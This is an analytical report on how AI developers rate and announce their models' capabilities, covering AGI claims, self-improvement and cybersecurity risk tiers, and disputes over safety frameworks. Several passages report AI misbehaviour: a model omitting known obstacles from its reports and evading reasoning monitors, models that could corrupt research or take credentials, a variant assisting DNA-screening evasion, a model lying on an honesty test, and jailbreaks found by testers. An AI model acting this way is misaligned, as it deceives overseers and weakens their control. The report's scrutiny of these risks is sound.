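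OpenAI also charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for Sol, but its customers were paying for a new model. The AGI claim and the product came out on the same day, so their effects can't be separated in any of the figures here. A cleaner test would need a publicly traded company whose executive claimed AGI on a day with no other news. Researchers could then compare its share price over the next few hours with those of similar companies.

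### What discourages a claim

In its Charter, OpenAI promises to assist a safety-minded rival that comes close to AGI first, and gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This promise discourages OpenAI from admitting that a *rival* is close to AGI, but not from claiming AGI for itself. It may even encourage such a claim, since no rival can get there first if OpenAI already has. But the promise probably has little influence on ratings, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether the condition applied.

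Securities law is a more serious constraint. In America, it forbids both listed companies and private companies that sell shares from misleading investors about facts that matter to them. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed purchases when human contractors were doing the work.

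These cases concerned facts that an investigator could check. "Welcome to the AGI era" is much harder to prove false, and courts usually hold that no reasonable investor relies on vague optimism. Brockman also presented his view as a personal opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about the documents a company files before selling shares to the public, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undermine its basis.

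Precise claims therefore carry the most legal risk. If OpenAI told investors that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work, they could ask for the evidence and for any contrary results, including GDPval. A remark about an "era" is less risky. In September, an executive gave a personal view and the launch materials made no formal claim. A cautious lawyer might well have recommended this approach, but a company that honestly considered the term AGI too vague for a formal statement would have done the same.

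A stock listing increases the legal risk of calling a model AGI. A company that goes public in the United States must publish a detailed prospectus, and investors can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving that the company intended to deceive them. The legal protection for many forecasts by listed companies doesn't cover an initial public offering. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed confidential paperwork for listings, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO*. OpenAI later delayed its plans, and by November it was reportedly expected to list in 2027. Anthropic seemed likely to list first, but in early November investors were still discussing what it was worth.

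A simplified example shows how much the threat of a lawsuit might deter exaggeration. Suppose an AGI claim raises the price of the shares a company sells by 1%, and the price falls by 10% when the claim turns out to be unfounded. If investors who sue successfully recover the whole fall, the company profits on average as long as the chance of a successful suit is below 10%, however many shares it sells. If the price instead falls by only the 1% it gained, the company roughly breaks even when it is certain to lose in court, and comes out ahead otherwise. Lawsuits therefore deter exaggeration mainly when a false claim also damages the company's wider reputation.

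Announcing that AGI has arrived may also hurt a developer politically, because it gives legislators a reason to act. At the Astra briefing, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company would hold back further scaling until it was more confident that it could monitor its models, according to Business Standard. Someone who heard both Brockman and Pachocki could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had built AGI and could not yet supervise its successor. Investors have reason to care about the political response. Bloomberg attributed part of the colder market in November to the prospect of new obstacles to building data centres after the midterm elections. Nothing connects that change to Brockman's words, but a claim of AGI could similarly reduce a company's value if it brought restrictions closer.

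### Modest ratings and other leaders' language

Some developers have voluntarily rated their models low on AGI scales. Morris and colleagues rated Google's own Bard as Emerging. This is only weak evidence against the idea that developers always exaggerate, because ChatGPT got the same rating, so Google did not look worse than its main competitor, and the researchers were writing a paper rather than launching a product. OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at the first of its five stages. Researchers and executives may be more candid in these settings because no customer is deciding what to buy.

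The leaders of other companies differ in how they use the term:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids it. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he called AGI imprecise and wrote instead of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which he thought could arrive as early as 2026.
- Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses the term but sets a high standard, requiring all the cognitive abilities that people have. In 2025 he dismissed talk of existing models as "PhD intelligences" as nonsense. By May 2026 he was saying that the industry stood in the foothills of the singularity, the point at which machines improve technology faster than people can predict.
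- Elon Musk of xAI has been the freest with predictions. In October 2025 he put the chance that his company's next major model, Grok 5, would achieve AGI at 10% and rising, and by the middle of 2026 he too was speaking of the singularity.

Musk's statements show how the term can serve different interests. In 2024 he argued in court that a competitor's model was AGI, which would have ended the competitor's licensing deal. The following year he gave his own unreleased model a one-in-ten chance of being AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the developers, said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively arrived. He benefits if customers believe that more computing produces AGI, though he wasn't rating a model of his own.

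Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, a higher valuation than OpenAI had reached two months earlier, although Amodei speaks of "powerful AI" rather than AGI. A developer evidently doesn't need to claim AGI to raise that much money. But Amodei's "powerful AI" is at least as ambitious as most definitions of AGI, so investors may have been responding to much the same promise.

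## AI research ability, which both scales rate

Developers treat the ability to do AI research as both a sign of progress and a risk. If a company praised this ability in an announcement but played it down in a safety document, the breadth of AGI scales couldn't explain the difference.

One test has been used to assess both AGI and risk. In October 2024, OpenAI researchers released MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning contests from the website Kaggle. A model that did well on it might qualify as AGI, according to Live Science's *Scientists design new 'AGI benchmark' that indicates whether any future AI model*. The researchers also warned that models able to improve their own training code could advance faster than people could make them safe. OpenAI's best model at the time, o1, reached at least bronze-medal standard in 16.9% of the contests. A revised MLE-bench is now one of the five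 tests OpenAI uses to rate the danger of AI self-improvement.

Other companies also present research ability as progress. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", which he considered the first step toward superintelligence, according to Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence*. The Indian Express' *AI models are getting better at training other models, Anthropic study finds* notes that people have repeatedly treated the ability to train other models as a key sign of AGI. Safety policies treat the same ability as a hazard, because models that speed up research could create new dangers faster than developers can find and contain them.

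Whether a company's announcements conflict with its danger ratings depends on the exact definitions behind each.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High in AI self-improvement if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A Critical model can fully automate AI research. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay, quotes OpenAI's two signs of this. The early sign would be "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The late sign would be making a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

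The High threshold concerns a model's effect on the whole research staff, which no single test score can measure. Giving every researcher a good assistant would roughly double the research workforce, minus the time spent on supervision. An AI assistant might add more than one person's work, because it doesn't need to sleep. The late sign that a model has reached Critical is progress at five times the 2024 pace. OpenAI could therefore automate a fair amount of its research before any model reached High, and far more before one reached Critical.

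### The research intern and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High in self-improvement on 3 September 2026, the same day its president welcomed the AGI era. Three days later, in *Research acceleration* (2026), the company said that by its own measurements it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI also said that "people still set our research priorities". It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

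These two statements can both be true, because an intern ranks well below a mid-career engineer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Few managers would call an engineer who needed help that often highly performant. The milestone may also describe more than Astra, since OpenAI can combine released models with tools and models it uses only in-house.

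The word "intern" is more modest than the definition, though, because an ordinary intern couldn't do everything that a skilled researcher does in a few days, even with unlimited time. Axios also reported OpenAI's statement that Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. Models were therefore already contributing to OpenAI's most important project, though it was unclear how much.

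OpenAI used five tests to answer it:

| Test | What the model must do | How OpenAI scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find what went wrong in OpenAI's own experiments | Share of 41 real bugs resolved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write low-level code for OpenAI's own chips | Correctness, and speed compared with existing code |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model faster | Share of the original training time saved |
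| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model in five hours | Share of the gap closed between the untuned model and its tuned version |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine-learning problems | Rank among strong reference solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to daily research. Each bug had taken experienced OpenAI researchers hours or days to fix. In six of the tasks, a model must rediscover misbehaviour by an AI system, or a faulty training environment, without a hint about what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI described this as a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but "below our indicative threshold for High capability".

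The card's text doesn't state that threshold, though it does state thresholds for the biology tests, such as 36.4% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Each bug is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so Astra would have missed an 80% threshold by one bug and a 90% threshold by five. Luck also matters in a sample of 41, since a score of 32 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 63% to 88%. Astra may therefore have been a close case or a clear failure.

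OpenAI reported that Astra did well on other tests, performing strongly on KernelGen and beating Sol on NanoGPT. The best human solution on NanoGPT scores 72.38%, which means it trains the small model in about 28% of the original time. OpenAI cautioned that success at this scale doesn't show that a model can design and run the far larger training runs behind OpenAI's own products. That caution is reasonable, but it also means that a very good NanoGPT score could leave the rating unchanged.

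Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, used Astra early and ran more than 20 billion tokens through it. It concluded that Astra belonged to a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". Astra helped them choose and train models, label data and debug whole systems. Most of that is engineering with existing methods, whereas OpenAI's High threshold concerns the output of a leading research laboratory. Latent Space's conclusion is therefore compatible with OpenAI's rating of Astra below High, but it suggests that Astra was not far below.

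More evidence of this kind appeared after the launch. In November, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at MIT, and his collaborators reported that Astra had fixed a known bug in a small language model by editing its weights directly, raising the model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. But the models Astra repaired were thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher not involved in the work, thought Astra could probably do this only because its training had included similar experiments by people.

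OpenAI was more cautious in biology, where it rated Astra High as a precaution. A critic could ask why it didn't do the same for AI research, given that Astra solved 32 of 41 hard research bugs. One answer is that Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four biology tests for High, but fell short on the only research test whose score the card's text compares with a High threshold. A precautionary High rating for AI research would have been defensible, but the lower rating followed from OpenAI's own procedure if the unstated research threshold was sensible.

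OpenAI also had little to gain from underrating Astra here. The Critical rating in cybersecurity already required strict safeguards, so a High rating in self-improvement would probably have added few more. The publicity from a High rating might have hurt OpenAI more, since "self-improving AI" worries legislators and the public in a way that a score on kernel optimization doesn't.

### GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating

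OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is the first externally released OpenAI model to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) notes that Sol stayed below that threshold, though both models have the same ratings in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

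OpenAI used the same five tests as in September, so the new rating didn't result from a change of tests. It did sort them into two stages, with debugging and KernelGen in the initial stage and the three model-training tests in the secondary one. The most striking gain was GPT-6.2 Astra's on NanoGPT. But the new Astra and Sol scored very close to each other on OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's index of general capability, so it would have been hard to tell from a general index that only one of them had crossed the threshold.

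OpenAI had changed its tests earlier. It had tested GPT-5.2 on MLE-Bench and on three other tasks: reproducing its engineers' code changes, replicating published papers, and solving research problems that had held up its staff. It introduced the present set of tests with the GPT-5.6 models and reported that none of these models reached High. OpenAI said it replaced the older tests because models had come close to the maximum score on one, and another contained problems nobody could solve under test conditions. Both are good reasons to replace a test, but replacing tests that models have nearly mastered can also postpone a higher rating. Outsiders can only rule that out if they see old and new results for the same model.

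The two Astra ratings are 75 days apart. The jump on NanoGPT suggests that the newer model really was better at research, which is the simpler explanation for at least part of the change. Anyone who suspected in September that OpenAI was holding the rating down might instead see the short gap as confirmation that Astra had been near the threshold all along. If OpenAI had a policy of avoiding the High tier, it dropped that policy within those 75 days.

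In November, OpenAI presented the new Astra as better at research both to customers and to people concerned about safety. The model's danger rating rose, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls it "the best model in the world for scientists" and reports a score 9 percentage points above its predecessor's on a test of scientific work in a computer terminal.

The phrase "externally released" leaves open whether OpenAI had an internal model at High before November, but it isn't evidence that one existed, because a company would naturally specify which models a release document covers. Whether one existed matters more in this category than in others, because a model that speeds up AI research can have its full effect while only its developer has access, whereas a model that helps a criminal build a weapon is most dangerous after release. The risk may therefore have begun well before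 the public first got a High model.

OpenAI describes two main dangers from such a model. It could corrupt research that later decisions rely on, for instance by altering test results, producing bad training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. It could also use its access as a research agent to obtain passwords or other models' files. OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and strengthening the isolation of its internal training and testing.

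Some of OpenAI's own findings make these safeguards look less secure. OpenAI reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, which could spoil research unnoticed. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI published these results alongside the higher rating, so it wasn't presenting High as an achievement.

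The High rating is weaker evidence than the Critical rating in cybersecurity, however, because OpenAI would have lost little by giving it falsely. The company had already built much of the required protection, and it released the model on schedule with API prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra. The rating is still believable because the scores, safety findings and product claims all support it.

### Anthropic's share of automated work

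In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. That figure was for August, up from below 1% in February.

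Anthropic's system card, on the other hand, found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. Twofold acceleration is the company's own standard of danger, which version 2.2 of its policy defined as making two years of progress, at the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024, within one year.

To a casual reader, a company whose model writes most of its code and leads a quarter of its research ought to be moving at least twice as fast. A standard formula from computer engineering, known as Amdahl's law, shows why that doesn't follow. Let *f* be the share of the work that AI speeds up, measured by how long it used to take, and let *s* be how many times faster that share now goes. The rest of the work takes as long as before. A project that once took one unit of time now takes (1 − f) + f/s, so

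total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI finished its share instantly, f/s would fall to zero and the speed-up would be 1/(1 − f). With f at 0.26, that is 1/0.74, or about 1.35. So even if Claude instantly did all the work it leads, Anthropic's research overall would go only about 35% faster, because people would still do the other 74% at the old speed.

| Share of the work sped up | That share goes twice as fast | Four times | Ten times | Instantly |
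|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.50 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

To double the overall pace, AI must make half of the work instant or speed up a larger share by less, such as two-thirds of it by a factor of four. The 26% figure is therefore compatible with the finding of no twofold acceleration.

A study by Anthropic's fellows programme shows how large *s* can be in a narrow area. According to The Indian Express, automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, and they reduced each of ten kinds of misbehaviour in the models they trained. On average, the best automated method outperformed the proposals of experienced human researchers within six hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But people had chosen the goals and benchmarks,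 and the paper warns that the method works only to the extent that those benchmarks measure what researchers want. Large gains on such tasks do little for the overall pace if the tasks are a small part of the work.

### Why the 80% figure doesn't settle it

Anthropic's 80% figure is a share of merged code, and research also involves choosing questions, designing experiments, waiting for results and working out what they mean. If Claude sped up 80% of all research work, a twofold acceleration would be likely, since Claude would only need to do that work about 2.7 times as fast as people.

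Suppose an engineer spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and Claude writes 80% of it instantly. The engineer saves 8 hours and finishes the week's work in 32, a speed-up of 1.25. If checking Claude's code takes 3 extra hours, the speed-up falls to 40/35, or 1.14. For Claude's writing 80% of the code to double the pace by itself, coding would have to take up at least 62.5% of all research time (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), even if Claude wrote instantly and its code needed no extra checking.

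Lines of code are also a poor measure of time saved. Claude may write long stretches of routine code that an engineer would have produced quickly, while the engineer writes the few lines that take a day of thought. Because code now takes so little effort to produce, Anthropic may also merge a lot of code that its engineers would never have written, which raises Claude's share without saving them any work.

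### What the formula leaves out

The formula shows that Anthropic's statements can both be true, but not that the true acceleration is below twofold. The 1.35 limit depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong.

The most important assumption is that Claude speeds up only the work it leads. Researchers presumably also use it on the other 74%, to write code or analyse results under closer direction. If the work Claude leads goes ten times as fast and the rest goes 1.3 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.026 + 0.74/1.3), or about 1.7. The overall speed-up would reach 2 if the rest went about 1.56 times as fast, which is plausible for staff who use a strong model all day.

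The speed-up also depends on what the 26% is a share of. In the formula, *f* is a share of the time the work took before AI. If Claude instead leads 26% of the work measured by time spent now, each hour includes 0.26 hours of accelerated work, which would have taken 0.26*s* hours before AI. The speed-up in the amount of work done is then 0.74 + 0.26*s*, which has no ceiling of 1.35 and passes two once *s* reaches about 4.85. In that case, the two statements are compatible only if Claude's speed advantage is moderate or the extra work contributes little to progress.

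Other omissions make twofold acceleration harder to reach. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and a three-week experiment takes three weeks no matter who designed it. Suppose, as economists often do in simple models, that the pace of progress grows with the square root of both labour and computing power. Doubling the effective labour with the same number of chips would then raise the pace by only 41%, and doubling the pace would take four times the labour. Those exponents are a guess, but some limit of this kind must exist.

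Under the same rough model, OpenAI's High tier is below Anthropic's standard. If a good assistant for every researcher doubles effective labour, progress is 1.41 times as fast. Claude might therefore already qualify as High on OpenAI's scale while Anthropic truthfully reports no twofold acceleration. OpenAI's Critical tier requires fivefold acceleration, far more than either.

The 26% figure neither establishes nor refutes Anthropic's finding. Better evidence would be the pace of progress after accounting for larger budgets and more chips, and records of how long comparable projects took before and after staff began using Claude.

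### Complaints about late triggers and missing checks

*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that by the time a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold, it will be too late to respond. The essay dismisses the early sign, a superhuman research agent, because such a system would already outperform the best people. The late sign requires progress to be five times as fast for "several months". If that means six months, OpenAI could make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace (the essay rounds this up to about three) before the rule took effect. The author also expects that a company moving five times as fast would soon be moving ten or twenty times as fast. The essay notes that Anthropic used a twofold standard.

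The essay also argues that nobody could measure the late sign. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to tell whether two releases represent equal progress. Estimates of how fast training methods become more efficient are very uncertain. Even for the best-studied trend, one doubling could plausibly take anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The essay therefore warns that a fivefold acceleration lasting several months might already fall within the measurement error.

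OpenAI could reply that its safeguards begin before the Critical tier, at the High threshold, which the essay doesn't mention. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High while progress was presumably still well short of fivefold acceleration, and this brought extra monitoring. That answers part of the complaint, but the obligation to halt development applies only at Critical, so a company could pass High and then accelerate for a long time with better monitoring and no duty to stop.

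The essay proposes instead that OpenAI should halt when its models reach a time horizon of two months on METR's measure, meaning that they succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two months. This limit would be more concrete but expensive to test, because someone would have to assemble a varied set of two-month tasks and pay people to complete them for comparison. Attempting 20 such tasks once each would take 40 months of skilled labour. A reader argued in a comment for stopping immediately, because each new model makes a pause harder. The author agreed that this would be ideal but considered a future limit easier to defend politically.

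The complaint about outside checks is harder to answer. According to the essay, self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 system card for which OpenAI had no external evaluator. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again named outside testers for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. Confidentiality explains some of this, since the debugging test uses OpenAI's private experiments and KernelGen uses the company's own chips. But an outside laboratory with early access could run something very similar to NanoGPT, PostTrainBench Lite and MLE-Bench Revised, because they rely on small or public models and machine-learning contests.

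The biology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show what OpenAI might gain from outside testing. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, got access on 26 October and delivered its first findings four days later. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every time. SecureBio found the fault and OpenAI corrected it in less than three weeks, before the launch.

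### How each company's statements hold up

OpenAI did not contradict itself in September, because its AI intern worked under direction and often needed help, which falls short of giving every researcher a mid-career engineer. A stronger criticism is that the company chose a convenient measure. It defined the intern milestone, measured its own progress and announced that it had succeeded. In the same week, it published a debugging score of 78.05% without stating the threshold in the text. The simplest remedy would be to print the threshold next to the score. In November its reporting was consistent, because it used the same tests and assigned the higher tier at the same time as it made stronger claims to customers.

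Anthropic's published figures don't contradict its finding on acceleration either. The 80% figure is the most convenient of its measures, since it sounds close to full automation but is little evidence of pace. The 26% figure is more relevant, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and a modest change in what counts as "leading" could change the figure a lot. Still, publishing the coding figure would have been an odd way to look advanced to investors and harmless to regulators, because it gave critics their best argument against Anthropic's reassuring conclusion. Tom's Hardware reported it as part of a warning that Claude was helping to build its successors faster than expected.

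Anthropic's position will become harder to defend if the share of work that Claude leads keeps rising. Once that share passes half, even the strictest version of the formula will allow a twofold acceleration, so Anthropic will need direct evidence that its research pace has not doubled.

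## How developers have applied and changed their risk tiers

Developers have been assigning risk tiers in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and revising the policies behind them, since well before any public model reached OpenAI's High tier for AI research. If they understate risk in their ratings, some of those decisions should have reduced their own obligations without good evidence that the danger was lower.

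In the table, a decision raises the burden if it commits the developer to more safeguards, testing or delay than the developer would otherwise have faced, and lowers the burden if it commits the developer to less.

| Date | Decision | Burden | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a danger | Lowered | No known incident |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds safeguards against models that defy its intentions | Raised | No known incident |
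| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself weaker safeguards if a competitor's are weaker | Lowered, if used | A similar clause at Anthropic |
| May 2025 | Anthropic applies its third safety level to Claude Opus 4 | Raised | No known incident |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Raised | Anthropic's decision in May |
| August 2025 | xAI releases a coding model that exceeds its limit on lying | Lowered | xAI's own promise, a week earlier |
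| September 2025 | Google deletes a line tying its safeguards to other developers' | Raised | No known incident |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Raised | California's safety law, in force since January |
| February 2026 | OpenAI decides that this rating doesn't require safeguards against misalignment | Lowered | The same law |
| February 2026 | Google upgrades Deep Think, citing danger tests of an older model | Lowered | No known incident |
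| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Lowered | Competitors' rapid progress |
| September 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity | Raised | A break-in by OpenAI's agents in July |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Raised | Incidents in July and September |

Seven of these decisions raised the burden and six lowered it, but the count means little because the cases are not a random sample. Companies publicize their precautions, and watchdogs look for violations. The most important case, a low rating for a dangerous model, could go unnoticed if nobody outside the company repeated the tests.

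The kind of decision is more informative. All four tier ratings in the table raised the burden. The decisions that lowered it concerned the rules: which dangers count, what a tier requires, or whether a rule covers a particular model. Developers may therefore be rating their models fairly honestly while limiting what an honest rating costs them. (It may also be that high ratings simply make the news more often than low ones.)

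### Precautionary ratings in biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its third level of protections, which it had designed with chemical and biological weapons in mind. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) report in the GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model had definitively passed the threshold for those protections. The decision led to the filters, blocked customers and exemptions that Karnofsky later described.

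OpenAI made a similar choice in July with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates software for its user. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the agent met the threshold. The rating required live monitoring of conversations, and OpenAI has applied the corresponding safeguards to its later GPT-5 models too.

Neither decision followed a known incident, and both came before California's law. OpenAI had already announced in June that its models were approaching the threshold. It also had the advantage that Anthropic, a major competitor, had accepted similar burdens two months earlier. Since a high biological risk rating attracts few customers, these two decisions are among the best evidence that developers don't always rate risk as low as they can.

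### The evidence behind low ratings

If a developer understated its models' risk, the understatement would appear in its low risk ratings. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had justified their low ratings. His main complaint was that the companies published test results without explaining why the results meant a model was safe.

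OpenAI's o3 model did so well on one biology test that the test was almost no longer useful, and it matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI still rated o3 below High, though it said its models were "on the cusp" of that threshold. It didn't say what result would have led to a High rating. Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests but gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 below its third risk level and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Opus 4, though that doesn't show Sonnet 4 was safe.

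Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' tests failed to draw out what the models could do. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had measured 0.51, though Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research, then allowed the model several attempts and reported about 0.72. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

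In all these examples, the developer's method made the model look less dangerous, which fits the suspicion. But weak elicitation lowers scores whether or not anyone intends it to, and Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked the examples. Meta's model also turned out not to have dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta rated it correctly despite faulty reasoning.

OpenAI has since explained some of its ratings better. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) covers a coding model released in February 2026. In it, OpenAI names three skills that past severe cyberattacks all required, assigns a test to each, and says that a model must excel on all three to count as High. OpenAI says the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough. Stein-Perlman had asked for this kind of reasoning, but the card's text still gives no pass mark for any of the tests.

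The scoring also made a finding of danger more likely. On OpenAI's simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time (1 − 0.95^16).

Once a developer puts a model in a high tier, much of its discretion shifts from judging what the model can do to judging whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours looking for "universal jailbreaks", methods that reliably get past the safeguards, and found six complete ones. OpenAI promised to fix them but decided that they needn't block the release. It judged the remaining risk "sufficiently minimized", which outsiders can't easily check either.

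### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It passed 12 of 15 simulated network scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution, because it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate set of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI had said when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 that it expected to cross the threshold soon.

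Because of the rating, OpenAI held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale, and allowed sensitive uses only through a vetting programme, according to Fortune (2026). The company also sent suspicious requests to a weaker model, though it expected this to affect very little traffic, according to *Cyber Safety*, its page for developers. On a deliberately difficult test set, only about 24% of the model responses that OpenAI's monitor flagged should have been flagged, so security professionals could expect false alarms.

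OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also requires protections against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity, because a misaligned model with strong hacking skills could disable the systems meant to contain it. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these protections. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It said it had meant to require the protections only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

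This condition has some basis in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which describes the danger of a model escaping its controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But that phrase is in the column that describes the risk, and the column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, took cybersecurity to be the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed.

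OpenAI could also have made its argument within the framework by writing a formal safeguards report. One claim the company can use there to show that a misaligned model is safe is that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. It would have needed evidence for that claim, but it acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. Some of the evidence in its card suggested that the model could work autonomously. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of work.

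OpenAI applied two standards of proof to the same model. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that capability, but treated long-range autonomy as absent even though it had no robust way to rule that out either. A consistently precautionary developer would have assumed the model had both capabilities. OpenAI did monitor the model's internal use, but only after the fact, and conceded that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a safeguards report.

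The critics' reading fits the text better. OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant, but it announced that meaning in the same document as the rating that would have triggered the safeguards. Nobody with authority has publicly ruled on the question. In February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### The findings on Google and xAI

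The Midas Project has also accused Google and xAI of breaking their own rules. Gallagher, who writes for the group, argues the case against each company but includes the companies' replies.

Google promises to test for dangers again when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it upgraded Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing tests applied, and that Google had also carried out further safety evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on 3.1 Pro.

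If so, users spent seven days with a model whose danger tests Google had not published. Google would have broken a promise about disclosure and given a reporter a misleading answer, but its risk rating would not necessarily be false. It may well have tested the new model and found nothing alarming.

The xAI case is clearer because the company had set a numerical limit. In August 2025 it said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher responds that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do. It is also hard to see why xAI would publish the limit without mentioning an exception it needed within days.

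A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. One would expect this result from a developer that skews its scores, but also from one that trains a model until it passes, which is the purpose of having a limit, so one score isn't enough to tell which happened.

### Astra's Critical rating and what it cost

OpenAI first raised the possibility of a Critical rating on 7 August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the tier. The pause in non-compliant work and the extra monitoring began then, more than three weeks before the rating.

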